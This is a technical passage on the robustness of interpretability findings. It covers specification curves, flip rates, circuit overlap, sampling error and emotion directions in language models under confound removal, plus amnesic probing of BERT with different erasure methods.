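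A small p-value in this test is evidence against the hypothesis that the effect is zero in every specification. That is less useful for confound removal, because a specification that leaves the confound in will show an effect even if the property has none. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, by the developers of the specification curve package specr, says that they had long thought it unclear when a joint test is appropriate.

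### Directions and similarity matrices

For two directions u and v, the usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two random directions in a space of d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. A cosine above chance is therefore weak evidence that two methods found the same direction. Cosine similarity also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If one coordinate is much larger than the others, two directions can have a cosine near 1 while differing in all the rest.

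Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. In the worked example, the directions found with SPLICE and with no removal have a cosine of 1, but both are 50 degrees from the true direction.

Some claims concern the relations among many concepts, for example that fear is closer to anger than to joy. For these, the researcher computes a matrix containing the similarity of every pair of concepts under each specification, then compares the matrices. A common measure is Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of entries and checks whether both matrices put them in the same order:

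τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

This comparison can give a different result from the cosine. If two specifications produce sets of directions that differ only by a rotation, every direction changes but the matrix stays the same. The matrix entries are not independent, because each concept contributes to several of them. With twenty concepts, each contributes to 19 of the 190 entries. A significance test should therefore shuffle the concepts rather than the individual entries.

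### Sets of components

Researchers usually compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of components or connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. A difference in size also limits the overlap, so a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 100 has an overlap of only 0.1.

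Two circuits overlap more by chance when they cover more of the model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a study of how circuits vary with analysis choices, gives the expected overlap as roughly k/(2E − k) for two random sets of k connections from a model with E connections. For sets of 200 connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections, this is 0.003. For sets containing half of the connections, it is 0.33.

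### Verbal conclusions

To measure disagreement between conclusions, a researcher needs a fixed rule that turns each result into a claim. Mahale wrote the rule as code before running the main analysis. The flip rate is then the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, yield different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of specifications that yield a given claim, N is the total number of specifications, and the sum runs over all claims. The modal share is the largest n divided by N.

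Suppose a researcher tests whether a probe can read difficulty beyond length, using three removal methods, two layers and two sets of problems. All twelve specifications are defensible, and they give these answers:

| Removal method | Middle layer, set 1 | Middle layer, set 2 | Late layer, set 1 | Late layer, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residualising | No | No | No | Unclear |
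| LEACE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The counts are 7, 3 and 2, so

F = 1 − (7·6 + 3·2 + 2·1) / (12·11) = 0.62

and the modal share is 7/12, or 0.58. A flip rate is easier to interpret next to its maximum. Mahale gives the maximum for k claims as 1 − 1/k, which is 0.67 for three claims, but this is accurate only for large grids. Twelve specifications split evenly among three claims would give 0.73.

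The flip rate also depends on how many categories the rule divides the claims into. If the researcher merged "no" and "unclear" into "not supported", F would fall to 0.53 with no change in the underlying results.

Suppose the researcher adds five near-copies of one matching specification, which pair texts whose lengths differ by up to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 tokens. All five give "yes". The counts become 12, 3 and 2, F falls to 0.49 and the modal share rises to 0.71. The finding looks more robust, although the researcher has learned almost nothing. Five near-copies of an "unclear" specification would instead give counts of 7, 3 and 7, with an F of 0.67 and a tie for the most common answer. Simonsohn and colleagues leave out redundant specifications for this reason, but researchers still have to judge which ones are redundant.

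A modal share of 0.58 therefore means that 58% of the analyses in the researcher's declared grid gave the most common result, not that the claim has a 58% probability of being true. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on plotting multiverse results, reports that scholars tend to prefer this kind of interpretation to treating a multiverse as an estimate of the true effect, and argues that current plots do little to support the interpretation they prefer.

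### Finding the choice responsible

A researcher can find out which choice causes the disagreement by recomputing F only among specifications that share an option. In Mahale's version of the formula, g stands for a group of specifications with the same option and c for a claim:

F_within = 1 − Σ_g Σ_c n_gc(n_gc − 1) / Σ_g n_g(n_g − 1)

In the table, each removal method has four specifications. Holding the method fixed lowers F from 0.62 to 1 − (12 + 6 + 6)/36, or 0.33, so almost half of the disagreement disappears. Holding either the layer or the problem set fixed raises F slightly, to 0.63, because the calculation then excludes pairs that differ only in that choice, most of which agree.

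Changing one choice at a time can miss patterns that depend on a combination of choices. For example, both "unclear" answers come from the late layer with the second set of problems, and neither comes from matching. To find such patterns, the researcher has to look at the table itself or hold several choices fixed at once.

For a numerical effect, the equivalent is a variance decomposition. It splits the variance of the estimates into the part between options and the part within them:

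Var(b) = Var(mean of b for each option) + mean(variance of b within each option)

If the first term makes up most of the total, that choice accounts for most of the spread. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) also recommends reporting "model influence", which measures how much the results depend on one modelling choice.

The researcher should decompose the quantity that the claim is about. In Mahale's circuits, the interaction between the ablation method and the comparison prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric used to score circuits accounted for 0.7%. But holding the scoring metric fixed reduced the flip rate more than holding any other choice fixed, so someone who looked only at circuit size would have standardised the wrong choice.

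Okubo applies the same decomposition to causal diagrams. Suppose that two specifications that suit a diagram with length as a common cause give separations of 1.9 and 2.1, and two that suit a diagram with length as a mediator give 3.0 and 3.2. The total variance is 0.3125, of which 0.3025, or 97%, lies between the diagrams. The results barely vary within each diagram, so the spread reflects uncertainty about whether length is a common cause or a mediator rather than a fragile finding.

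One of Okubo's real examples is the extra pay that union members receive. Across all combinations of control variables, one estimate in five was negative and the robustness ratio was only 1.05. Researchers disagree about whether occupation and industry are confounders or mediators, but the estimate was positive and significant under each of six candidate causal diagrams. A seventh plausible diagram allowed no valid estimate from the available controls, so the positive result still depends on one of the other six being correct. Pooling can also hide disagreement, because in Okubo's simulations the usual summaries could rate a finding as robust even when the effects implied by different diagrams differed by a factor of five.

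### Sampling error

Each specification's result also depends on which texts the researcher happened to use. This sampling error is separate from the spread across choices. Using more texts reduces sampling error, but different methods can still give different results. Testing more specifications on the same texts does not reduce the sampling error in each result.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, show what goes wrong when researchers combine specifications as if they were separate studies. Suppose K analyses of one dataset each have a standard error s, and the true effects they estimate have a standard deviation τ (unrelated to Kendall's τ). The standard error of their average is

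treating them as separate studies: √((s² + τ²)/K)
allowing for the shared dataset: √(s² + τ²/K)

With s = 0.15, τ = 0.10 and 100 analyses, the first formula gives 0.018 and the second gives 0.150. The first would approach zero as K grew, even if every analysis were a copy of the same one, while the second never falls below the error of a single analysis. The second formula assumes that all the analyses use exactly the same data, an assumption Bartoš and colleagues chose as a cautious upper limit.

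Sampling error can also look like disagreement between methods. Two specifications might give effects of 0.30 and 0.26, each with a standard error of 0.14. Only the first is significant at the 5% level, so the result would count as a flip under a rule based on significance, although the estimates are nearly the same. A better method is to resample the texts many times, run both specifications on each resample, and check how much the difference between the two estimates varies. Okubo compares causal diagrams in this way.

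#### Sampling error in circuit discovery

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured sampling error for circuits. The methods they studied score each connection by how much the output changes when the researcher replaces the signal passing along it, then average the scores over a dataset and use them to select a circuit. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so researchers usually approximate them from gradients.

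In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact scores across inputs was often close to half the mean, and for the approximate scores it often exceeded the mean. To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement, and reran the whole procedure on each. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561 across three small models and three tasks. Since the method stayed the same, the differences between circuits come from the data.

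Fresh datasets from the same source gave a higher average overlap, 0.790. If the datasets were the same size, fresh sampling and resampling should produce roughly similar variation, so ordinary sampling error may be smaller than the 0.561 implies. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

They also changed the method while keeping the data fixed. On a task about comparing years, two settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. An overlap of 0.086 means they shared 3 connections. To judge such a difference fairly, we need the resampling result for the same model and task. If resampling alone gives an overlap of 0.56, an overlap of 0.5 between two methods is little evidence that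 the methods disagree.

Claims about language models in general also depend on the particular models studied. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared models from the open Pythia family at four sizes, with nine training runs per size that differed in random seed. Attention heads that focus on the previous token appeared at a similar stage of training in every run, but their position in the model varied more. The position results also changed when Trott measured attention differently, while the timing results did not.

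### Null baselines

To judge whether a result exceeds chance, researchers need to know what the same procedure produces on data with no real effect. Confound removal can push this baseline below the usual chance level, as in Snoek and colleagues' brain scans, or far above it, as in Hamdan and colleagues' shuffled speech features. Every null dataset should therefore go through the same removal as the real data in each specification.

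The result also depends on what the researcher shuffles. A researcher can shuffle hurricane names freely if any storm could have received any name. But hard problems tend to be longer than easy ones, so shuffling the difficulty labels across all texts would break the link between difficulty and length as well as the link between difficulty and the activations. In the worked example, the difference of means would then average (0, 0) over the shuffles, and the confound's contribution of 2.4 would count as evidence for difficulty.

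Shuffling the labels only among texts of similar length solves this. It preserves the relation between difficulty and length, and the null difference of means becomes (0.72, 2.4). Subtracting this from the real difference of (2, 2.4) removes the confound and leaves 1.28 in the number that carries difficulty, which is the same separation that residualising gives.

Random circuits used as a baseline should have the same sizes as the real ones. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, claims from real circuits seemed less stable than those from random circuits, but when he compared circuits of equal size, those from real circuits seemed more stable. Large random circuits touch every component of the model, so they all lead to the same claim. If a study uses random directions as a baseline for a direction cleaned by neutral-text projection, it should project the random directions in the same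 way.

### A specification curve for brain recordings

Sen Sarma, Boruah and Srivastava (2025), in *How Robust Are fMRI- and EEG-Based Representational Similarity Analysis?*, applied specification curves to THINGS, a collection of brain recordings from people looking at pictures of objects. Neuroscientists use such recordings to build a matrix of how differently the brain responds to each pair of objects, and can compare it with one from a neural network. Sen Sarma and colleagues tested whether the brain matrix stays the same when the processing changes.

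For functional MRI, which measures blood flow, they used one participant's responses to 720 kinds of object. They varied five parts of the processing:

- three ways of normalising each scanning run
- four ways of normalising the whole recording
- whether to standardise the responses
- two ways of choosing a model of how blood flow follows brain activity
- seven ways of marking out brain regions

There are 336 specifications, including the original. Kendall's τ measured how closely the matrix from each alternative agreed with the original matrix. Tests showed that this agreement exceeded that in shuffled data for 126 of the 335 alternatives, or 38%.

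The analysis of EEG, which measures voltage at the scalp, used five people's responses to 200 images. It varied the electrodes, the time window and the number of image sequences held out for testing, and all 250 specifications passed.

Sen Sarma and colleagues conclude that the EEG analysis is robust and the MRI analysis is not. This contrast is weaker than it appears, because the EEG grid did not vary normalisation and so may have contained milder choices. The MRI test also measures agreement with the original processing, so a better alternative could fail if the original were flawed. The researchers used only 19 shuffled datasets for MRI and 10 for EEG. A standard permutation test with 19 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/20 (0.05), so the shuffles alone cannot support their threshold of 0.025.

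The main limitation for confound removal is that the researchers never varied the noise regressors, which are used to remove effects such as head movement from the MRI signal, though they acknowledge that other reasonable sets exist. Their results therefore show sensitivity to normalisation and region definition, but can't show whether the findings also depend on which confounds are removed or how.

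To find which choices were responsible, they trained a decision tree to predict from a specification's options whether it would pass. The number of scanning runs used to mark out a region was especially informative. The specification least sensitive to changing a single option used five runs and skipped normalisation of the whole recording. Only one such change made it fail, so it is more stable within the grid, though not necessarily more accurate.

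They also used another MRI dataset to retest a published claim that networks trained on both images and text match activity in the hippocampus better than networks trained only on images. They tested 52 specifications, which combined 13 normalisation schemes with two ways of modelling blood flow and two ways of selecting brain locations. Networks trained on both images and text did not match significantly better in any specification, and image-only networks matched significantly better in half of them. In a neighbouring region, many of the results fell into groups of 13 that favoured different kinds of network. Because there were 13 normalisation schemes, this grouping suggests that normalisation mattered little in that region and that the other two choices largely determined which network seemed to match the brain best.

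## Emotion directions before and after confound removal

Several researchers have measured the same properties of emotion directions with and without confound removal, so their results help show how much the removal changes findings. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Because things other than emotion could affect activation along these raw vectors, they then applied neutral-text projection with neutral dialogues and a 50% threshold.

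The main axis of variation among the vectors ordered emotions by valence, and the second ordered them by arousal, meaning how activated or calm a feeling is. Positions on these axes correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Hollowell, who replicated the study, quotes none of the original's results for raw vectors, so the comparison between raw and cleaned vectors has to come from the replication and other later work.

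### A replication in Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell used Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, in its base version, which has not been trained as an assistant. For the replication, Hollowell kept the original list of emotions, the prompts and the 50% threshold. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their texts, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues. In the dialogues, a person asks an AI assistant for help with things like programming or history, and neither expresses any feeling.

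Cleaning removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors. A vector that loses 18% of its squared length turns by about 25 degrees. Hollowell then computed the principal components of the 171 vectors and correlated them with human ratings from 1977, which cover 45 of the emotions. The table gives the results for layer 31 of 46 and for the model's token embeddings, which contain no context.

| Correlation with human ratings | Raw | Cleaned |
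|---|---|---|
| Valence, layer 31 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Arousal, layer 31 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Valence, token embeddings | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Arousal, token embeddings | 0.28 | 0.18 |

At layer 31, cleaning raised the valence and arousal correlations by at most about 0.05. With only 45 emotions, the 95% intervals after cleaning are wide, from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Cleaning may have mattered so little because every emotion has 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, so differences in topic cancel when one average is subtracted from another, much as they do in matching.

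Hollowell concludes that much of the valence structure is already present in the token embeddings, whereas "the network has to build arousal for itself". With cleaned vectors, the embeddings reach 67% of the layer-31 correlation for valence but only 27% for arousal. With raw vectors the figures are 56% and 46%, so most of the contrast disappears. A difference between correlations of 0.38 and 0.28 could easily be chance in a sample of 45.

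#### Choices that matter more than cleaning

Arousal depends much more on other analysis choices than on cleaning.

| Analysis | Correlation of the second component with arousal |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.67 |
| Raw vectors | 0.62 |
| NRC-VAD, a newer set of ratings | 0.64 |
| Warriner, another set of ratings | 0.50 |
| Random sets of 27 emotions | 0.43 (median) |
| Layer 26 instead of layer 31 | −0.41 |

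The second and third components explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, so a modest change in the data can mix them or swap their order. At layer 26, the two components together have a multiple correlation of 0.71 with arousal, close to the 0.75 at layer 31. The two components therefore predict arousal about equally well at both layers, but arousal aligns with the second component only at layer 31.

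Hollowell counts an axis as replicated only if it is stable across emotion sets and layers. Arousal does not meet this requirement, but valence does, with an average correlation of 0.735 across layers 27 to 34. The choice of stories can also affect the correlation. According to Hollowell, van der Ben and colleagues found that the arousal correlation in two other models peaked at 0.17 to 0.21 with one set of stories and at 0.41 to 0.45 with another.

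#### Confounds left after cleaning

Hollowell also ran the cleaned vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents and recorded the token where each one activated most. For 90 of the 171 vectors, this token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66%), so the problem comes partly from looking only at extreme values. For "desperate" and "surprised", most of the top passages had no relevant emotional content, and both sets included a patent for a combustion engine. Hollowell does not give these figures for the raw vectors, so it is unclear whether cleaning reduced the problem.

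### Two Qwen models

Cleaning had a much larger effect in two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a collection of labelled online comments. They tested how these directions relate to positive or negative sentiment in film reviews (SST-2) and tweets (TweetEval).

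Khan and colleagues applied the 50% rule to 12,810 neutral comments. In both models, a single component explained over 99% of the variance at the layer they studied, so the rule removed one direction, and any threshold up to 99% would have done the same. The component may largely reflect text length. They averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, and in many language models the first token has a far larger activation than the rest, so its contribution to the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Correlating the component with the number of tokens would test this.

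Such a large component dominates the scores of any direction that overlaps with it even slightly. In the 0.5B model, if 1% of a direction's squared length lies along the component, the component accounts for at least 79% of the variance in that direction's scores on neutral text. This explains why single directions detected emotions so much better after cleaning. Averaged over all layers and emotions, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.88 in the 0.5B model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the 3B model.

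Khan and colleagues also made a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotions from the average of the four positive ones. They compared it with a sentiment direction built from labelled tweets. Cleaning raised the cosine between the two from 0.08 to 0.72 in the 0.5B model and from 0.17 to 0.66 in the 3B model. These changes mean the valence direction turned by at least 41 degrees in the 0.5B model and 32 degrees in the 3B model.

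Probes, by contrast, became slightly less accurate with cleaned directions. In the 0.5B model, a probe trained on a text's eight emotion scores predicted the sentiment of tweets with 88.7% accuracy using raw directions and 88.0% using cleaned ones. In the 3B model, the accuracies were 90.7% and 90.1%. Cleaning also lowered accuracy slightly on film reviews. A trained probe can weight the eight scores so that the large component cancels out, which has the same effect as cleaning.

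#### Steering

Khan and colleagues steered the model by adding or subtracting the valence direction at every token of the text. They measured the change in the log-probability of answering "positive" minus that of answering "negative", and used 50 random directions of the same length for comparison. The table shows this change at the highest steering strength, 5% of the size of the activation.

| Model and dataset | Raw valence | Cleaned valence | Median random direction | Strongest random direction |
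|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SST-2 | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.042 | 0.219 |
| 3B, SST-2 | 0.342 | 1.208 | 0.140 | 0.473 |
| 0.5B, TweetEval | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.057 | 0.187 |
| 3B, TweetEval | 0.276 | 1.214 | 0.136 | 0.590 |

The cleaned valence direction had a larger effect on sentiment than the strongest random direction in every case, including at the two lower strengths, while the raw valence direction never did. The raw direction probably has a weaker effect because both directions have the same length when added to the model, and part of the raw direction's length lies along the component that cleaning removes, which apparently does little to sentiment.

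Raw valence did not beat the strongest of 50 random directions, but it had roughly 2 to 2.4 times the effect of the median one. If the random effects follow a bell curve, raw valence would exceed about 80% to 90% of them, which leaves its effect in doubt but does not rule it out. The random directions did not go through the cleaning step, but this hardly matters because removing one direction from a random 896-dimensional vector typically takes away about 0.1% of its squared length.

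The choice of layer may have favoured the cleaned directions in the steering tests. Khan and colleagues report steering results only for layer 14 in the 0.5B model and layer 18 in the 3B model, which they picked because cleaned directions recognised emotions well there. Raw directions might steer better at another layer, so a fairer test would select their layer separately. The choice cannot explain the gain in AUROC, which is averaged over all layers.

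#### Ablation

Khan and colleagues then removed the whole space spanned by the emotion directions. The 3B model's accuracy on SST-2 fell by 4.17 percentage points with raw directions but only 0.33 with cleaned ones. However, removing the raw space also changed the model's activations more, by 8.1% of their squared size compared with 3.9% for the cleaned space. Removing a random space of the same dimension changed them by only 0.35%.

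For a fair comparison, each removal was scaled down until it changed the activations as much as removing a random space did. Judging by the reported sizes, this meant removing roughly 20% to 40% of the emotion component. The table shows how much more accuracy the models lost under these scaled removals than under random removal. Its p-values are corrected for eight tests using Holm's method.

| Dataset and model | Extra loss, raw (points) | Extra loss, cleaned (points) | p, raw | p, cleaned |
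|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval, 0.5B | 2.39 | 2.23 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| TweetEval, 3B | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| SST-2, 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.298 | 0.566 |
| SST-2, 3B | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.110 | 0.566 |

All four effects on TweetEval are significant at the 5% level, and none of those on SST-2 are. Cleaning does not change whether the effect is significant for any model or dataset. The flip rate is 0.57 across all eight results and zero within each dataset.

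The results for the 3B model on TweetEval are fragile, because a second method of correcting for multiple tests gave intervals that include zero. It is also unclear whether the effect differs between the datasets, because the uncorrected 95% intervals for raw directions in the 3B model overlap heavily (0.22 to 2.05 on TweetEval and 0.12 to 1.09 on SST-2). Khan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory, and they had already inspected the TweetEval examples in earlier work.

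The ablations also do not show that the models use emotion itself. The emotion space contains between 41% and 67% of the squared length of the sentiment direction, so removing that space also removes much of the information about sentiment.

### A shared direction in a speech model

In the Qwen models, cleaning removed something that had little to do with sentiment, whereas Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, removed something the emotions had in common. Kuli used Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, and computed a direction for each of four emotions (angry, happy, surprised and sad) by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for speech with that emotion. Steering with the angry or surprised direction produced speech that an automatic classifier rated as happy more than as the intended emotion.

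Kuli therefore found the direction that the four emotions shared most, their leading principal component, and projected it out of each. At layer 24, the cosine between angry and happy went from +0.69 to −0.56. It looks as if cleaning had revealed that the two are opposites, but the projection forces nearly all of this change. If two directions have a cosine of c with each other and cosines of p and q with the direction being removed, their cosine afterwards is

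(c − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

The angry, happy and surprised directions had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction. With c = 0.69 and p = q = 0.89, the formula gives −0.49, and raising p or q makes the result more negative.

A simple case shows why this isn't evidence about anger and happiness. Suppose the average activations for angry, happy, surprised and neutral speech are four points equally far apart, so that no two emotions are especially similar or opposed. The directions from neutral to the three emotions then have cosines of +0.5 with one another. Removing the direction they share leaves three vectors that add up to zero and have cosines of −0.5 with one another. The same happens with any three equally similar directions, so only the 0.06 difference between Kuli's result and −0.5 could be specific to angry and happy speech.

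The sign of such a cosine also depends on the baseline. Hollowell subtracted the average over all emotions, which removes whatever the emotions share before confound removal begins. If Kuli had done the same, much of the shared component would have been absent from the directions.

The steering results are more informative. Kuli kept different shares of the common component and measured the classifier's probability for the intended emotion.

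| Share of the common component kept | Angry | Happy | Surprised | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.139 | 0.647 |
| 50% | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.044 | 0.644 |
| 25% | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.043 | 0.658 |
| 0% | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.031 | 0.701 |

Removing half of the component improved steering toward anger, and the angry score exceeded the happy one for the first time. Removing all of it almost eliminated the effect. Kuli describes the final score of 0.016 as below the rate for unsteered speech, but the paper's own results give that rate as 0.001, so a small effect remained. Sadness barely overlapped with the shared direction and changed little, which suggests that the other changes come from removing that direction rather than from altering the vectors in general.

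Kuli concludes that the shared component carries part of what makes angry speech sound angry. If so, removing all of it is excessive because that removes part of the emotion. Noise may also contribute, because the angry direction keeps at most about a fifth of its squared length after full removal, and scaling it back to its original length more than doubles any noise in it.

The best setting differed for each of the four emotions, although some of the differences are small. A single rule will therefore remove too much from some emotions and too little from others. Choosing each emotion's setting by its steering score would avoid this, but the score would then no longer be independent evidence that the direction works. Kuli also relied on one classifier, with no human listeners.

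### The effect of extraction choices

Extracting a direction involves many choices, even before any confounds are removed. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 21 emotions from twelve models with up to 8 billion parameters, computed the similarity between every pair of emotions within each model, and correlated the results across models. With the same extraction method, the correlations between five instruction-tuned models from different families or generations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. A sixth instruction-tuned model, a small Gemma, correlated less strongly with the rest.

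Changing the method within a single model led to much lower agreement.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads emotional passages or writes emotional stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight details of the story-writing method | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight details include the number of stories and the layer and token from which the researcher reads the activation. Results from two studies of the same model can therefore differ more than results for two different models within one study. A correlation near zero could also mean that at least one of the extractions was mostly noise.

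Numerical precision matters mainly when the rounding is coarse. Hollowell compared vectors computed at 16-bit and 32-bit precision and found cosines of at least 0.9998 between them. Kuli used an 8-bit version of Moshi, so the speech results may depend on the lower precision.

Jeong tried a correction for models in which all activations point in nearly the same direction, but did not test cleaning. The correction subtracts a constant from each model's similarities and divides them by another. As Jeong points out, this can't change a correlation between models, so it doesn't test whether a finding is robust. Projecting the dominant directions out of the activations or vectors before computing the similarities could change the result.

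That would matter most for the base version of Gemma-3 1B. Its activations for unrelated neutral sentences have an average cosine of 0.997, and its emotion similarities correlate at only about 0.2 with those of any other model. Jeong treats these low correlations as unreliable rather than as evidence that the model represents emotions differently.

Hollowell and Khan et al. report the effect of cleaning through other measures, so it is hard to place on the same scale. In Gemma 2 27B, the effect looks small compared with those in the table. In the Qwen models, it is large for single directions and small for probes. Hollowell has released the raw and cleaned vectors, so other researchers can correlate the two sets of similarities directly.

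### Claims that survive cleaning

The claim that sentiment can be read from emotion scores holds in both Qwen models with either raw or cleaned directions. Khan and colleagues also trained classifiers to correct the model's sentiment predictions by combining these scores with the model's own answer. Switching between raw and cleaned directions changed the classifiers' accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, even on 20,000 Amazon reviews from outside the training data. The link between valence and the main axis in Gemma 2 27B also holds with both kinds of directions, as does the effect of ablation on TweetEval, subject to the reservations about the 3B model.

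Claims about a single direction are less robust. In the Qwen models, confound removal is needed for the valence direction to align closely with sentiment and to clearly outperform random directions in steering. Removing confounds may well be correct there, but the claim should then be described as one about the cleaned direction. In Gemma 2 27B, the claim that arousal is much less present in the token embeddings than valence also depends on confound removal.

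Hollowell reports the grouping of emotions into families only for cleaned vectors, so whether the grouping depends on cleaning remains untested. The groups also vary with the random seed of the clustering algorithm. Groupings from different seeds agree at 0.69 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. Neither Hollowell nor Khan and colleagues tried a threshold that would have removed a different set of neutral-text components, so their results compare only one amount of cleaning with none.

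## Whether a model uses a property: results under different erasure methods

Erasing the emotion directions lowered the Qwen models' accuracy on tweets more than erasing random directions did. Researchers use this kind of comparison to test whether a model uses a property. The result depends on the erasure method, because erasure can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the property.

### Amnesic probing

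Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the comparison into a procedure:

1. Train a probe to check that the property can be read from the activations.
2. Erase the property, pass the altered activations to the rest of the frozen model, and measure how much worse it does its own task.
3. Remove the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage, there is no evidence that the model uses the property.
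4. Add the true labels of the property back to the erased activations and retrain the output layer. If performance does not recover, the erasure removed something else as well.

One study used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to erase six grammatical properties from the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. In the main test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so the unmodified model was right 94% of the time.

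| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (such as subject) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
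| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the first four properties at this point but not the phrase boundaries, although a probe can read those too. They also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance. However, with six properties, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 or higher to be significant, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can read a property the model doesn't use.

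Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to at least 92% for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 74%. This check is fairly lenient because retraining the output layer may recover some accuracy without the labels. A fairer test would compare this accuracy with the accuracy after retraining on the erased activations alone.

In another test, BERT had to guess a hidden word from context. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences its guess changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "a" to "final". BERT may rely on part of speech to choose function words. Another possible explanation is that erasing the determiner class partly erases the word "the", because English has so few determiners that the average activation for the class is probably close to the activation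 for "the".

### The same test with newer erasure methods

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on BERT for three of the six properties. They could not get the data for the other three, so the findings on named entities and phrase boundaries still rest on INLP alone. The table shows how many more points of accuracy BERT lost from erasure than from random removal, so a negative number means random removal lowered accuracy more.

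| Property | Original INLP | INLP repeated | Mean projection | LEACE | Claim that BERT uses the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 5.3 | −4.1 | 14.5 | 6.9 | Reverses when INLP is repeated, holds with the newer methods |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 44.2 | −9.7 | 28.5 | 23.1 | Reverses when INLP is repeated, holds with the newer methods |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 27.7 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 3.8 | Holds throughout, but the effect weakens |

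One of the original null results also changes with other erasure methods. When the word was hidden, Elazar and colleagues' model scored 4.67% both after erasing grammatical role and after random removal, so they had no evidence that BERT used grammatical role. In the same setting, mean projection lowered the score by 12.1 points more than random removal did, and LEACE lowered it by 8.3 points more.

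The ranking of properties by importance is less stable across erasure methods than the claims about whether the model uses them. Erasing the 12 parts of speech mattered more than erasing grammatical role under the original INLP, but less under both newer methods. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because each erasure removed a different number of directions.

Restoring the labels gave about 97% accuracy for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, compared with 87% to 97% after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the two newer methods remove the property more precisely. They tested one model and report one run of each experiment.

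#### Random changes in INLP

INLP removes up to one direction per class in every round. The later classifiers increasingly fit chance patterns, so their directions are close to random. The number of rounds depends on the classifiers' random starting weights. For the 45 parts of speech, INLP removed 585 directions in the original study and 765 in the repetition.

This difference affects the control as well as the erasure, because the control removes as many random directions as INLP removed. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. Removing k random dimensions out of d should leave an activation whose cosine with the original is about

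√(1 − k/d)

This gives 0.83 for k = 240 and 0.06 for k = 765, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured 0.83 and 0.05. For grammatical role, they removed 779 random directions, which is enough to delete the whole activation. The model then scored 4.67%, the same score as in Elazar and colleagues' test where erasure removed everything.

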